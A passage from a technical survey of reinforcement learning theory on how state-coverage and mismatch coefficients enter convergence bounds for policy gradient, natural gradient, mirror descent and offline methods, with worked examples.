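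A finer argument lowers the factor to $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58. Let $M(x)$ be the charge for leaving out every state with a ratio above $x$. The charge in the exact formula is $c\int_c^\infty M(x)\,x^{-2}\,dx$. If the best subset bound is $B$ before the outer division by $1-\gamma$, then $M(x)$ must be at least $B-x\,\varepsilon_\mu$ for every $x$. Substituting this into the exact formula and minimising over $c$ shows that the exact bound, before the same division, is at least $(1-1/e)B$.

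### Averaging the ratio

We could also keep all the states and average the squared ratio over $\mu$, so that a rare state counts in proportion to its weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_s d^*(s)g(s)\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_s\frac{d^*(s)^2}{\mu(s)}}\;\sqrt{\sum_s\mu(s)\,g(s)^2}.$$

In the four-state example, the sum under the first square root is 11.6, while the largest ratio is 1,000. If training has reduced the root-mean-square of $g$ to 0.001, the gap is at most 0.034. But a small average is a weaker condition than a small root-mean-square. If we know only that $g$ averages 0.001 and never exceeds 10, its mean square could be as large as 0.01, and the bound is then 3.4, about three times the best subset bound.

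*A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini, 2023) uses a mean-square ratio of this kind, over state-action pairs, for policies represented by a neural network or another general function. Its method fits the action values by regression, and the regression error leaves a floor under the final gap. The floor is proportional to the square root of the mean-square ratio and to one plus the largest ratio between $d^*$ and the current policy's own visits. Averaging therefore reduces only part of the dependence on rare states, and a state missing from the sampling distribution still makes the mean-square ratio infinite.

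### Charging for the first departure

The subset bound charges for every step that the optimal policy spends outside $K$. We can do better by charging only once per run, as in the fixed-horizon argument that stops when the reference plan first enters an unsampled state. If $\tau$ is the first step at which the optimal policy, started from $\rho$, is outside $K$, the same argument with discounting and some remaining advantage inside $K$ gives

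$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[C_K\,\varepsilon_\mu+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big]\Big].$$

If we again imagine that a run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$ is the probability that it leaves $K$ before it stops. This is at most $d^*(\text{outside }K)/(1-\gamma)$, so the new bound is at least as good as the old one. The improvement depends on how long the optimal policy stays outside $K$. In the four-state example with states 1 to 3 in $K$, the bound is still 1.09 if the optimal policy visits state 4 for one step and never returns, but only 0.19 if it stays in state 4 once it gets there.

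### When the optimal policy lives in unexplored states

These bounds don't certify a trained policy, because they contain $d^*$, which the learner doesn't know. The learner can estimate $\varepsilon_\mu$ by restarting from $\mu$, and it knows $\mu$ if it chose it, but nobody could calculate 1.09 from the four-state training run. The bounds do explain which restart distributions work and why a badly neglected state need not ruin a result. To turn them into a certificate, the learner would need a limit on how often *any* policy can visit the states the learner has neglected. Some exploration algorithms establish such a limit, and *Curious Explorer* (Miani, Parton and Romito, 2021) describes one of them.

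The bounds are also uninformative if the optimal policy spends most of its time in states that $\mu$ misses. In the two-state example with every episode starting at $s_0$, $\varepsilon_\mu$ is zero at the current policy and the unexplored mass is 0.9, so the subset bound is $10\times0.9\times10=90$, although the true gap is 8. Counting only the first departure lowers the bound to 9, but the optimal value is also 9, so the bound still guarantees nothing.

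We can get more out of the same information by changing the policy we compare with, since the subset bound, like Scherrer and Geist's theorem, holds against any policy. For any comparator $\pi'$, with $C_K$ now the largest ratio of $d^{\pi'}_\rho$ to $\mu$ in $K$,

$$V^\pi(\rho)\;\ge\;V^{\pi'}(\rho)-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[C_K\,\varepsilon_\mu+\frac{d^{\pi'}_\rho(\text{outside }K)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

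In the two-state example, the comparator can be the policy that always stays at $s_0$. It has value 1 and never leaves the states that $\mu$ covers, so the learned policy has value at least 1. The gap to the optimum is then at most $9-1=8$, which equals the actual gap.

A comparator can be far better than the current policy and still be well covered. Suppose the example has a third state $M$, which the agent reaches from $s_0$ by a new action, "turn". The best action at $M$ gives a reward of 0.8 at every step. Let half of the episodes start at $s_0$ and half at $M$, with none at $U$, and suppose training reaches $\varepsilon_\mu=0.001$. The subset bound relative to the optimal policy, which still goes to $U$, is again 90. The policy that turns and then plays well at $M$ is worth $0.9\times8=7.2$, and its largest ratio to $\mu$ is $0.9/0.5=1.8$. The learned policy is therefore worth at least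 $7.2-10\times1.8\times0.001=7.182$, which is within 1.82 of the optimal value. Most of that difference comes from never going to $U$, and further training from this $\mu$ is not guaranteed to remove it, however long it runs.

The inequality holds for all comparators at once, so we don't have to name one in advance either, and the learned policy has the best guarantee that any of them gives.

### The same split for a fixed dataset

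Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem of this kind for learners that have only a fixed dataset, in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each candidate policy, their method finds all the value functions consistent with the data, meaning that the value at one step roughly matches the reward plus the discounted value at the next. It scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives the starting state, and returns the policy with the highest score.

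Their theorem compares the returned policy with any policy $\pi'$ in the class, for any constant $C_2\ge1$, and splits the shortfall into an on-support error and an off-support error. The on-support error is proportional to $\sqrt{C_2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. The constant appears under a square root because regression controls squared errors. The off-support error sums the excess $(d^{\pi'}-\nu)_+$ over states and actions, where $\nu$ is any distribution whose ratio to the data distribution $\mu$ is at most $C_2$. With an ordinary density ratio, the smallest possible excess is $(d^{\pi'}-C_2\,\mu)_+$, as in the knapsack formula.

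For states without data, the subset bound always uses the ceiling of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Xie and colleagues instead multiply the excess by how much the value functions not ruled out by the data differ at those states, so poor coverage adds nothing to their bound if the function class generalises well enough to determine the values there. They measure the ratio in a similar way, through prediction errors, and their measure never exceeds the largest density ratio.

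Xie and colleagues describe the split as "purely a proof technique", so their method gets the best $C_2$ in hindsight without any tuning. Earlier offline methods set an explicit limit on the density ratio inside the algorithm, and the user had to tune it. Such tuning is awkward offline because there is no reliable way to test the resulting policy. If the data came from a policy in the class, that policy can serve as the comparator. Its ratio is 1, so the returned policy is worse than it by at most the statistical and approximation error.

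This version of the method has to evaluate every candidate policy. Xie and colleagues also give a computationally efficient version, but its error shrinks only as $n^{-1/5}$ for general function classes, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the first version.

### Clipped occupancies

An algorithm can also do the splitting itself, by leaving out visits that the data don't support. In *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*, Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023) do this for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They estimate a policy's *occupancy*, the probability of being in each state at each step, from data that may miss some states.

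No method can estimate a policy's true occupancy where the data contain nothing, but the data can support a smaller quantity, the *recursively clipped occupancy*. The calculation starts with the known distribution of first states. At each step, it caps the occupancy of every state at a fixed multiple of that state's frequency in the data, caps the probability of every action in the same way, and passes only what is left to the next step. The clipped occupancy is never larger than the true one, and the two are equal if the data cover the policy.

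Suppose a policy reaches state $x$ at step 3 in 30 per cent of runs, the data reach it in 1 per cent, and the cap is ten times the data's frequency. The definition then counts 10 per cent of all runs at $x$ and drops the other 20 per cent. If every run that reaches $x$ goes next to a state $y$ where data are plentiful, the dropped runs are still not counted at $y$ or at any later step. This resembles the penalty for first departures, since a run that leaves the supported region is not counted again.

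Huang and colleagues proved that the number of episodes needed to estimate the clipped occupancy to within $\varepsilon$ grows as the square of the sum of the caps, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. Doubling every state cap keeps more of the policy's visits but quadruples the data required. The policy with the highest estimated clipped return then has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the highest true clipped return, and hence of the value of the best policy that the data fully cover.

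Bounding the two kinds of error separately also keeps the bounds from growing exponentially. Huang and colleagues consider problems where the transition matrix has rank $k$, and build their dataset one step at a time, using the estimates at each step to decide what the learner samples at the next. If we bound the total error directly, the bound is multiplied by $1+k$ at each step. With $k=5$ and twenty steps, a unit error at each step grows to about $7\times10^{14}$. If we bound the estimation error separately, the unit errors only add up, to 20. The missing mass grows at each step by at most $4k$ times the estimation error accumulated so far, for a total of at most 3,800.

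The method has to check every candidate policy, so it isn't practical for large policy classes. *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient* (Huang and Jiang, 2024) replaces the search with gradient ascent on the clipped return. Since rewards are not negative, the clipped return never exceeds the true return, and it equals the true return for a fully covered policy. A policy that maximises the clipped return is therefore at least as good as the best fully covered policy.

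The sharp cap causes trouble for gradients. The slope of $\min(x,c)$ is 1 below the cap and 0 above it. If a policy's occupancy lies right at the cap, a tiny estimation error puts it on the wrong side and changes the gradient by a fixed amount, however accurate the estimate. Huang and Jiang use a smooth version instead,

$$\sigma(x,c)=\big(x^{-b}+c^{-b}\big)^{-1/b},\qquad b>1.$$

At $x=c$ this equals $0.71c$ for $b=2$ and $0.96c$ for $b=16$. A larger $b$ follows the sharp cap more closely, and the error in the best return is of order $H^2/b$ for $H$ steps. However, the number of samples the guarantee requires grows as $b^2$.

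With enough data the method reaches a nearly stationary point, but Huang and Jiang could show that this point is nearly optimal only by assuming that the data cover all policies. Clipping can make the gradient vanish, so a policy may be stationary even if it mostly visits states far from the data. The subset bound avoids this problem because its split is used only in the proof and doesn't change the training objective.

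### States that are rare for the optimal policy too

A moderate ratio doesn't ensure that a finite dataset contains the states that matter. If the data come from the optimal policy, every ratio is 1. But a state that this policy visits in one run out of a thousand still has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a dataset of 1,000 runs.

If the ratio to an optimal policy is bounded, the number of runs needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Wang, Cui and Du (2022), in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that it grows as $1/(\varepsilon\Delta)$ if there is also an *action gap* $\Delta$, meaning that in every state the best actions beat all the others by at least $\Delta$. For $\Delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is $10^4$ instead of $10^6$, ignoring the other factors.

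Wang and colleagues proved that a bounded ratio to an optimal policy isn't enough to improve on this rate, even though with an action gap a finite number of samples in each state is enough to identify the best action for certain. Their lower bound also grows as $1/(\varepsilon\Delta)$. The obstacle is a state that both the optimal policy and the data visit with a probability of order $\varepsilon$. Learning the right action there takes at least about $1/\varepsilon$ runs, because the state has to turn up in the data, and choosing the wrong action lowers the return by about $\varepsilon$. Leaving such a state out of $K$ adds a term of order $\varepsilon$ to the subset bound, so guaranteeing a smaller suboptimality gap requires including it.

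Wang and colleagues remove $\varepsilon$ by assuming that every state-action pair an optimal policy uses appears in the data with probability at least $P$. About $H^3/(P\Delta^2)$ runs are then enough to identify an exactly optimal policy. This assumption is stronger than a bounded ratio, because it implies a ratio of at most $1/P$, while the ratio can be 1 even when $P$ is tiny.

Ties between actions cause a different problem for offline learners. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (2023) shows that, with general function classes, coverage of a single optimal policy is hard to exploit, but coverage of every optimal policy, including those that change their rule from step to step, is enough. The proof works forward one step at a time. If the learned policy has acted optimally so far, some optimal policy reaches the same states, so the data cover them and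 the next action is optimal too. If an action gap leaves only one optimal action in each state, covering one optimal policy is enough.

Suppose two actions at the start are tied because they lead to separate corridors, each worth 9 to an agent that plays well. If the data cover only one corridor, an offline learner may pick the other and play badly there. The subset bound needs to cover only one corridor, because $\varepsilon_\mu$ measures the true advantages of the learned policy. If that policy picks the uncovered corridor and earns nothing there, but would play well in the covered one, the action leading to the covered corridor has an advantage of 9 at the start. With a restart weight of 0.1 on the start state, $\varepsilon_\mu$ is at least 0.9. A learner that can run its own policy would detect this from its low returns, but a fixed dataset contains no such runs.

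## Can a different update rule remove the dependence on coverage?

The ratio of state distributions enters the guarantees for gradient ascent because each update changes the policy at a state in proportion to how often training visits that state. With one parameter for every state and action, the natural policy gradient, which Kakade proposed in 2001, removes this weight exactly. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 2,000 updates, whatever the number of states and actions. The bound for projected gradient ascent was $1.9\times10^{14}$ updates in the two-state example with a one per cent restart weight.

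The bound of 2,000 contains no mismatch coefficient, but it requires the exact advantage of every action in every reachable state. A learner that has to estimate the advantages needs data from those states.

### How the visits cancel

Ordinary gradient methods measure the size of a step by how far the parameters move, whereas the natural gradient method measures it by how much the action probabilities change, averaged over the states the policy visits. It does this by multiplying the gradient by the (pseudo-)inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how sensitive the policy is to each parameter.

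For softmax policies with one parameter per state and action, $F$ splits into a separate block for each state. Applying a block to the advantages at its state gives

$$d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a),$$

which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Inverting $F$ therefore turns the gradient into $A^\pi/(1-\gamma)$, up to a constant at each state that doesn't affect the probabilities. The factor $d^\pi(s)$ has gone, and with step size $\eta$ the update is

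$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)=\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\frac{\exp\!\big(\eta A_t(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z_t(s)},$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage under the current policy $\pi_t$ and $Z_t(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An advantage of 1 has the same effect in a state that takes up half of the agent's time as in one that takes up a millionth of it.

In the two-state example, "good" always beats "bad" by exactly 1 at $U$, so every update raises the log-odds of "good" by $10\eta$. Suppose "go" and "good" both start with probability 0.01, and $\eta=(1-\gamma)^2\log 2$, or about 0.007, the smallest step size for which the bound of 2,000 holds from a uniform starting policy. After 37 updates, the probability of "good" passes 1/9, above which "go" is the better action. By then the probability of "go" has dropped to 0.0023. The policy is within 0.1 of the optimum after about 140 updates in total, whereas ordinary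 softmax gradient ascent needed a few hundred million from the same start.

The contrast is greater if "good" starts at 0.001. Under ordinary softmax ascent, the probability of "go" falls by a factor of roughly $10^{46}$ before it recovers. Under the natural gradient, it falls by a factor of about 40 and begins to recover after 70 updates.

### Why the bound has no ratio

The proof takes logarithms of the update, which expresses each advantage through the change in the policy:

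$$A_t(s,a)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}+\log Z_t(s)\right].$$

Substituting this into the performance difference lemma for an optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives

$$V^*(\rho)-V_t(\rho)=\frac1\eta\sum_s d^*(s)\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})+\log Z_t(s)\Big].$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current policy's action probabilities at $s$ are from the optimal policy's. The KL terms telescope when summed over $T$ updates, and they contribute at most $\log|A|/\eta$ in total if the first policy is uniform.

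The terms $\log Z_t(s)$ remain. They are never negative, because the advantages average to zero and the exponential is convex. Applying the performance difference lemma to two successive policies shows that, for *any* distribution of starting states $\sigma$,

$$V_{t+1}(\sigma)-V_t(\sigma)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\sum_s\sigma(s)\log Z_t(s).$$

Agarwal and colleagues then choose $\sigma=d^*$. No episode has to start from $d^*$, since it appears only in the proof. The choice is legitimate because each update raises the value, or leaves it unchanged, from every state at once, and so also from an imaginary start in the states the optimal policy visits. The total improvement from that start is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ and averaging over the $T$ updates gives

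$$V^*(\rho)-V_T(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{\log|A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}.$$

The bound holds for the last policy as well as for the average, because the value never decreases from one update to the next. With $\eta\ge(1-\gamma)^2\log|A|$, the first term is no larger than the second, which gives the stated number of updates. A larger step size tightens the bound further.

Gradient ascent doesn't allow the same argument, because its progress at a state shrinks with the visits there.

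### Exact advantages in states the agent never sees

The chain on which exact gradients vanish shows how strong the assumption of exact advantages is. With $H=20$, the theorem guarantees a gap of 0.1 within $2\times21^2/0.1=8{,}820$ updates, starting from the random policy. Under that policy, the rewarded action in the last state has an advantage of at least 0.75, so the first update makes a large change there, and the improvement then spreads back to the start. But a learner relying on its own runs would need about 8.6 billion episodes to discover this advantage.

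The rescaling removes the visitation weight from the update, but the amount of data from each state still depends on how often the learner visits it. A state that appears in one of every $n$ episodes still takes about $n$ episodes to yield a single measurement. If the learner has no data at a state and leaves its estimate there at zero, the update doesn't change the policy there.

The theorem also leaves out states that no policy can reach from $\rho$, which does not weaken the guarantee. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so it has some chance of visiting every other state. The assumption therefore holds in principle even on the chain.

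### Coverage returns through the critic

In practice, a component called the critic estimates the action values or advantages that the policy update uses. Suppose the critic is linear, so that it predicts the action value as $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of $m$ numerical features of the state-action pair. Suppose also that the policy is a softmax of a linear function of the same features. A natural gradient step then fits $w$ by regression to returns from the current policy's runs and adds a multiple of $w$ to the policy's parameters.

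For two actions, and ignoring constants, Agarwal and colleagues bound the gap of the best policy found in $T$ updates by

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+D\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

The term with $T$ is the optimisation error. It shrinks more slowly than the $1/T$ of the exact case, but still contains no coverage ratio. The other term contains two errors of the critic, both mean squared errors:

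- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the extra error from fitting $w$ to a finite number of samples, compared with the best possible $w$. More data reduces it.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the error that even the best $w$ makes, because the true values aren't linear in the features. More data doesn't reduce it.

$D$ is again the mismatch coefficient. The *relative condition number* $\kappa$ (a different quantity from the $\kappa$ of Bhandari and Russo) compares two distributions through the features alone. If episodes start from state-action pairs drawn from $\nu$,

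$$\kappa=\max_w\frac{\mathbb E_{d^*}\big[(w\cdot\phi)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{\nu}\big[(w\cdot\phi)^2\big]},$$

where the expectation over $d^*$ draws a state from the optimal policy's visits and an action uniformly at random. It is the most that the mean square of a linear function can grow when we move from the starting pairs to the optimal policy's states.

The sampling error and the misfit of the best $w$ get different multipliers because the sampling error is linear in the features. It equals the difference between the fitted $w$ and the best $w$, applied to $\phi$, so its mean square under $d^*$ is at most $\kappa$ times its mean square under $\nu$. The misfit can have any shape, so only the largest ratio $D$ limits how much larger its mean square can be under $d^*$. Moving from $\nu$ to the policy's own visits contributes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ under the square root, and the performance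 difference lemma contributes two more.

A critic with a single feature $x$ shows the difference. Suppose the data come from states with $x$ near 0.1, but the optimal policy visits only states with $x=1$. $D$ is infinite because the data never include $x=1$. But an error in $w$ that shifts the prediction by 0.01 at $x=0.1$ shifts it by 0.1 at $x=1$, so $\kappa$ is only about 100. If the true values are proportional to $x$, enough data from states near $x=0.1$ will still give a good policy. If they stop being proportional to $x$ somewhere between 0.1 and 1, the fit can be almost perfect on the data and arbitrarily wrong at $x=1$.

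Agarwal and colleagues also give a sharper version of the theorem for this second case. It replaces $D\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ with the *transfer error*, the error of the best $w$ measured directly in the optimal policy's states. This error can be small even when $D$ is infinite, though the learner can't measure it without data from those states.

### Covering features instead of states

A good choice of $\nu$ keeps $\kappa$ at or below $m$, the number of features. Agarwal and colleagues find one by drawing the smallest ellipsoid that contains every feature vector and placing $\nu$ on state-action pairs whose vectors touch its surface. Together, these vectors leave no direction in feature space poorly sampled. The construction needs at most $m^2$ state-action pairs, and it uses only the features, not the transitions or the optimal policy.

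In the earlier problem with twenty yes-or-no features, the mismatch coefficient for a uniform $\mu$ can approach a million. If there are two actions, a linear critic with one weight for each feature and action has forty weights, so a suitable $\nu$ gives $\kappa\le40$. The learner must be able to start episodes at the chosen pairs, the same ability to restart that the earlier guarantees relied on. Starting every episode at the real start does not guarantee this bound on $\kappa$.

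In a table with one feature for each state and action, estimates don't generalise between state-action pairs, and $\kappa$ equals $D$ if $\nu$ draws states from $\mu$ and actions uniformly. The approximation error is zero, so the dependence on coverage is entirely in the term $\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$. In the two-state example, with the constants from the full theorem, a one per cent restart weight gives $\kappa=90$, and keeping the critic's term below 0.1 requires a mean squared error of about $1.4\times10^{-8}$. Splitting the restart weight evenly between the two states gives $\kappa=1.8$ and allows an error fifty times larger. If every episode starts at $s_0$, $\kappa$ is infinite.

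The data requirement is also high. With the simple stochastic regression that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the critic's contribution to the gap falls as $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of samples per update, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples. An exact least-squares fit improves the rate to $N^{-1/2}$, but only under further conditions, such as a $\nu$ that gives every feature direction enough weight.

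### Policy mirror descent

The natural gradient belongs to a larger family, policy mirror descent. At each state, these methods choose new action probabilities $p$ that maximise

$$\eta\sum_a p(a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)-B(p,\pi(\cdot\mid s)),$$

where $B$ penalises distance from the current policy. With the KL divergence as $B$, this is the natural policy gradient. With half the squared Euclidean distance, the method adds $\eta Q^\pi$ to the probabilities and returns to the nearest valid ones, and Xiao calls that version projected Q-descent. Xiao showed that both need at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates with a constant step size that is large enough. The choice of distance makes little difference. The speed comes from weighting the penalty at each state by the current policy's visits, which cancels the same weight in the gradient.

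The Euclidean version allows probabilities of exactly zero, so we can start it at the policy that always chooses "stay" at $s_0$ and "bad" at $U$, a stationary point that projected gradient ascent never leaves. With exact action values and $\eta=0.1$, each update adds 0.05 to the probability of "good", even while the policy does not visit $U$. The probability of "go" starts to rise on the fourth update, and after 25 updates the policy is exactly optimal.

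Xiao also proved a much faster rate for steps that grow by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each update. The number of updates is then

$$\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon},$$

which grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, but the mismatch coefficient is back. In this result, one distribution serves as both the training start and the evaluation start. The table compares the two bounds in the two-state example.

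| Share of starts at $U$ | $D$ | Constant steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Growing steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Constant steps, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ | Growing steps, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 2,000 | no bound | 2 million | no bound |
| 1% | 90.1 | 2,000 | 4,800 | 2 million | 11,000 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2,000 | 101 | 2 million | 232 |
| 100% | 1 | 2,000 | 53 | 2 million | 122 |

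Xiao singles out the case in the last row, where episodes start from the stationary distribution of the optimal policy, which is the distribution over states that the policy settles into and then preserves. The policy's visitation distribution is then that same distribution, and $D=1$. Here the optimal policy ends up at $U$ and stays there, so the guarantee covers only the value from $U$, not from $s_0$, where the agent really starts. Xiao cautions that, in general, the stationary distribution need not cover every state unless the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that the agent keeps returning to every state.

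In the tabular case, the fast rate does not require the coefficient either. As the step size grows without limit, mirror descent becomes policy iteration. With exact values, each iteration multiplies the largest gap over all states by at most $\gamma$, so 44 updates are enough to bring it from 10 to 0.1. Johnson and colleagues proved in 2023 that mirror descent matches this rate if the step sizes adapt to the current policy, according to Li and Wei's *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (2026).

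Li and Wei also study whether the policies converge, which doesn't follow from convergence of the values. If two actions are tied, a policy could drift between them forever while its value approaches the optimum. They prove that, for a broad class of distances and any constant step size, the policies converge to a single optimal policy. The policies reach it after finitely many updates with the squared distance, as in the 25-update example, but only approach it with the KL divergence. In the two-state example, the smallest advantage of a best action over its rival under the optimal policy is 0.8. With the KL divergence and the step size used above, each late update reduces the remaining gap by about 5 per cent.

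Because the policies converge, how often they visit each state converges too, so late in training the agent spends its time in nearly the same states as the optimal policy it is approaching. This doesn't help early in training, when the agent hasn't yet found those states. Li and Wei's updates also use exact action values throughout, rather than estimates from samples.

With inexact values, Xiao's fast rate holds only down to an error floor. If the critic's error is at most $e$ at every state and action, the bound allows a final gap of up to $4De/(1-\gamma)^2$. Bounding the error everywhere already amounts to full coverage, and Xiao meets this assumption by simulating runs from every state-action pair. The classical bounds for approximate policy iteration with errors of this kind have no factor $D$, which suggests that the factor comes more from the proof than from the method.

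### Neural networks and restricted policy classes

With a neural network, which can't set the policy at each state independently, the guarantees again depend on the ratios in several places. Alfano and colleagues allow the critic to train on data from any distribution, including old experience. Each update improves the policy up to an error that depends only on the mean-square ratio. Reaching the optimum also requires a bound $C$ on the largest ratio between the optimal policy's visits and those of every policy produced during training. For wide networks with one hidden layer, the number of samples needed grows as $C^5/\varepsilon^4$, and more data can't reduce the error below a fixed minimum.

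Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization*, analyse deep convolutional networks. An Atari screen has 100,800 numbers, but a few hidden quantities, such as the positions of objects, determine most of the picture. They prove that the sample count can depend exponentially on the number of hidden quantities instead of the number of pixels. If there are four, and the environment is smooth enough, the count grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$. This helps explain why a network can learn a value function over images. The formula leaves out factors for mismatch and concentrability, which they assume to be finite, so the result doesn't cover a policy that never sees an important part of the game.

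Most analyses of this kind also assume *closure*, which means that the best update within the policy class is close to the update an unrestricted tabular policy would make. They need this assumption because they treat the update at each state as a separate problem. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* replaces closure with gradient domination within the class. This condition requires the gap between a policy and the best policy in the class to be at most a constant $C_\star$ times the largest first-order improvement available in the class, plus a fixed error term.

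The paper's analysis measures the distance between two policies as an average over the states that the current policy visits. Two policies are then at most $\sqrt2$ apart, instead of $\sqrt{2|S|}$, so the bound, unlike the one for projected gradient ascent, does not include the number of states. In the paper's small example, bounds that rely on closure allow an error ten times the largest possible value, while the new theorem guarantees convergence to the best policy in the class.

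The policy class must be convex, meaning that a mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. Classes defined by neural networks often aren't. The bound also still depends on coverage through $C_\star$, which is $D/(1-\gamma)$ if the class contains every policy. The number of updates in the bound grows as $C_\star^3$ with the squared distance and as $C_\star^7$ with an entropy penalty. Measuring distance in the current policy's states therefore removes the bound's dependence on the number of states, but the bound is still worse when the policy fails to visit the right ones.

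### The other "distribution mismatch"

Some papers use "distribution mismatch" for a different problem, involving the discount factor. The policy gradient formula weights a state visited at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ a state visited at step 200 counts 13 per cent as much as one at the start. Many implementations, including common versions of PPO, omit this weight and sample uniformly from the states stored from recent runs.

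Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, prove that for tabular policies, with either the direct or the softmax parameterisation, the uncorrected updates still converge to the optimal value for any constant step size. They show that the updates meet Laroche and Tachet des Combes's condition that the total update weight at every state must be infinite. To do so, they assume that the starting distribution gives positive weight to every non-terminal state, and that every policy eventually ends each episode or, in tasks without episodes, that the environment is ergodic. The two-state example with all episodes starting at $s_0$ violates the first assumption, and it also violates ergodicity because the agent never returns from $U$.

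So this kind of mismatch is harmless in the limit when there is no coverage problem to begin with. It can still change the speed. For softmax tables with a unique best action in each state, Wang and colleagues find the exact late-training gap for both kinds of update, rescaled to the same overall step size. The gap under uncorrected updates, divided by the gap under corrected ones, approaches the average over states of

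$$\frac{\text{discounted share of time}}{\text{undiscounted share of time}},$$

with both shares taken under the optimal policy. Suppose there are two states with discounted shares of 0.1 and 0.9. If the undiscounted shares are 0.3 and 0.7, the average ratio is 0.81, so leaving out the discount speeds up late training, because it spreads the updates more evenly. If they are 0.02 and 0.98, the average is about 2.96, and the uncorrected method has nearly three times the gap after the same number of updates.

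Their guarantee is weaker for general policy classes. Under a smoothness assumption, the uncorrected method keeps returning to policies whose squared gradient, suitably normalised, is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^2$. These policies get closer to stationary as the discount factor approaches 1. But if the sampled states poorly cover those the optimal policy visits, a nearly stationary policy can still be as poor as the random policy on the chain.

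## Is good coverage at the start enough?

If the restart distribution $\mu$ covers the states that an optimal policy visits, so that the mismatch coefficient $D$ is moderate, projected gradient ascent reaches a near-optimal policy. Other methods can still fail from the same starting point, because training may lower the probability of the right actions or the policy class may contain no policies that use the coverage.

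### An exponential wait with exact gradients

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a problem with at most three actions per state on which softmax gradient ascent is extraordinarily slow. The conditions favour the learner. It has exact gradients, episodes start uniformly over all states, and the first policy chooses uniformly among the actions. With a uniform $\mu$, $D$ is at most $|S|$. Yet for any $\gamma$ above 0.96, any step size $\eta$ below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$ and a large enough state space, some such problem needs at least

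$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates before the gap, averaged over all states, falls to 0.07. Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The exponent on the number of states itself grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The core of the problem is a chain of numbered states whose length is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. At state $s$ the agent has three actions, which we can call "continue", "leave" and "gamble":

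- "Continue" pays nothing and leads, through a waiting state, to state $s-1$.
- "Leave" pays about 0.5 and ends the episode.
- "Gamble" pays very slightly less than "leave", and usually ends the episode too, but with a small probability it leads towards state $s-2$.

In the waiting state the agent can continue or leave for a reward of about 0.5. At the bottom of the chain, the right action gives a reward of about 1 and the wrong one about −1. Continuing everywhere is optimal and has a value of nearly 1 from any state in the chain.

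But "continue" is worth that much at $s$ only if the policy acts well at $s-1$. Before then, an agent that continues gives up in the waiting state and collects its 0.5 later than if it had left at once. Li and colleagues set the rewards so that "continue" is the worst of the three actions until the policy learns to act well at $s-1$. "Leave" is the best until the policy learns to act well at $s-2$, after which "gamble" is better than "leave".

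Let $T$ be the number of updates that state $s-2$ needs. During that time the parameter for "continue" at $s$ keeps falling. A softmax update multiplies an action's advantage by the action's own probability, so the fall slows down as the action becomes rarer, and after $T$ updates the parameter is near $-\tfrac12\log T$. (We leave out the factors of $\eta$ and $1-\gamma$.) The updates to the three parameters at a state always cancel, so the parameters keep summing to zero. Once "gamble" has overtaken "leave", the parameter for "leave" sinks to roughly the level of "continue", and the parameter for "gamble" must then be near $\log T$. The probability of "continue" is by then about

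$$\frac{e^{-\frac12\log T}}{e^{\log T}} = T^{-3/2}.$$

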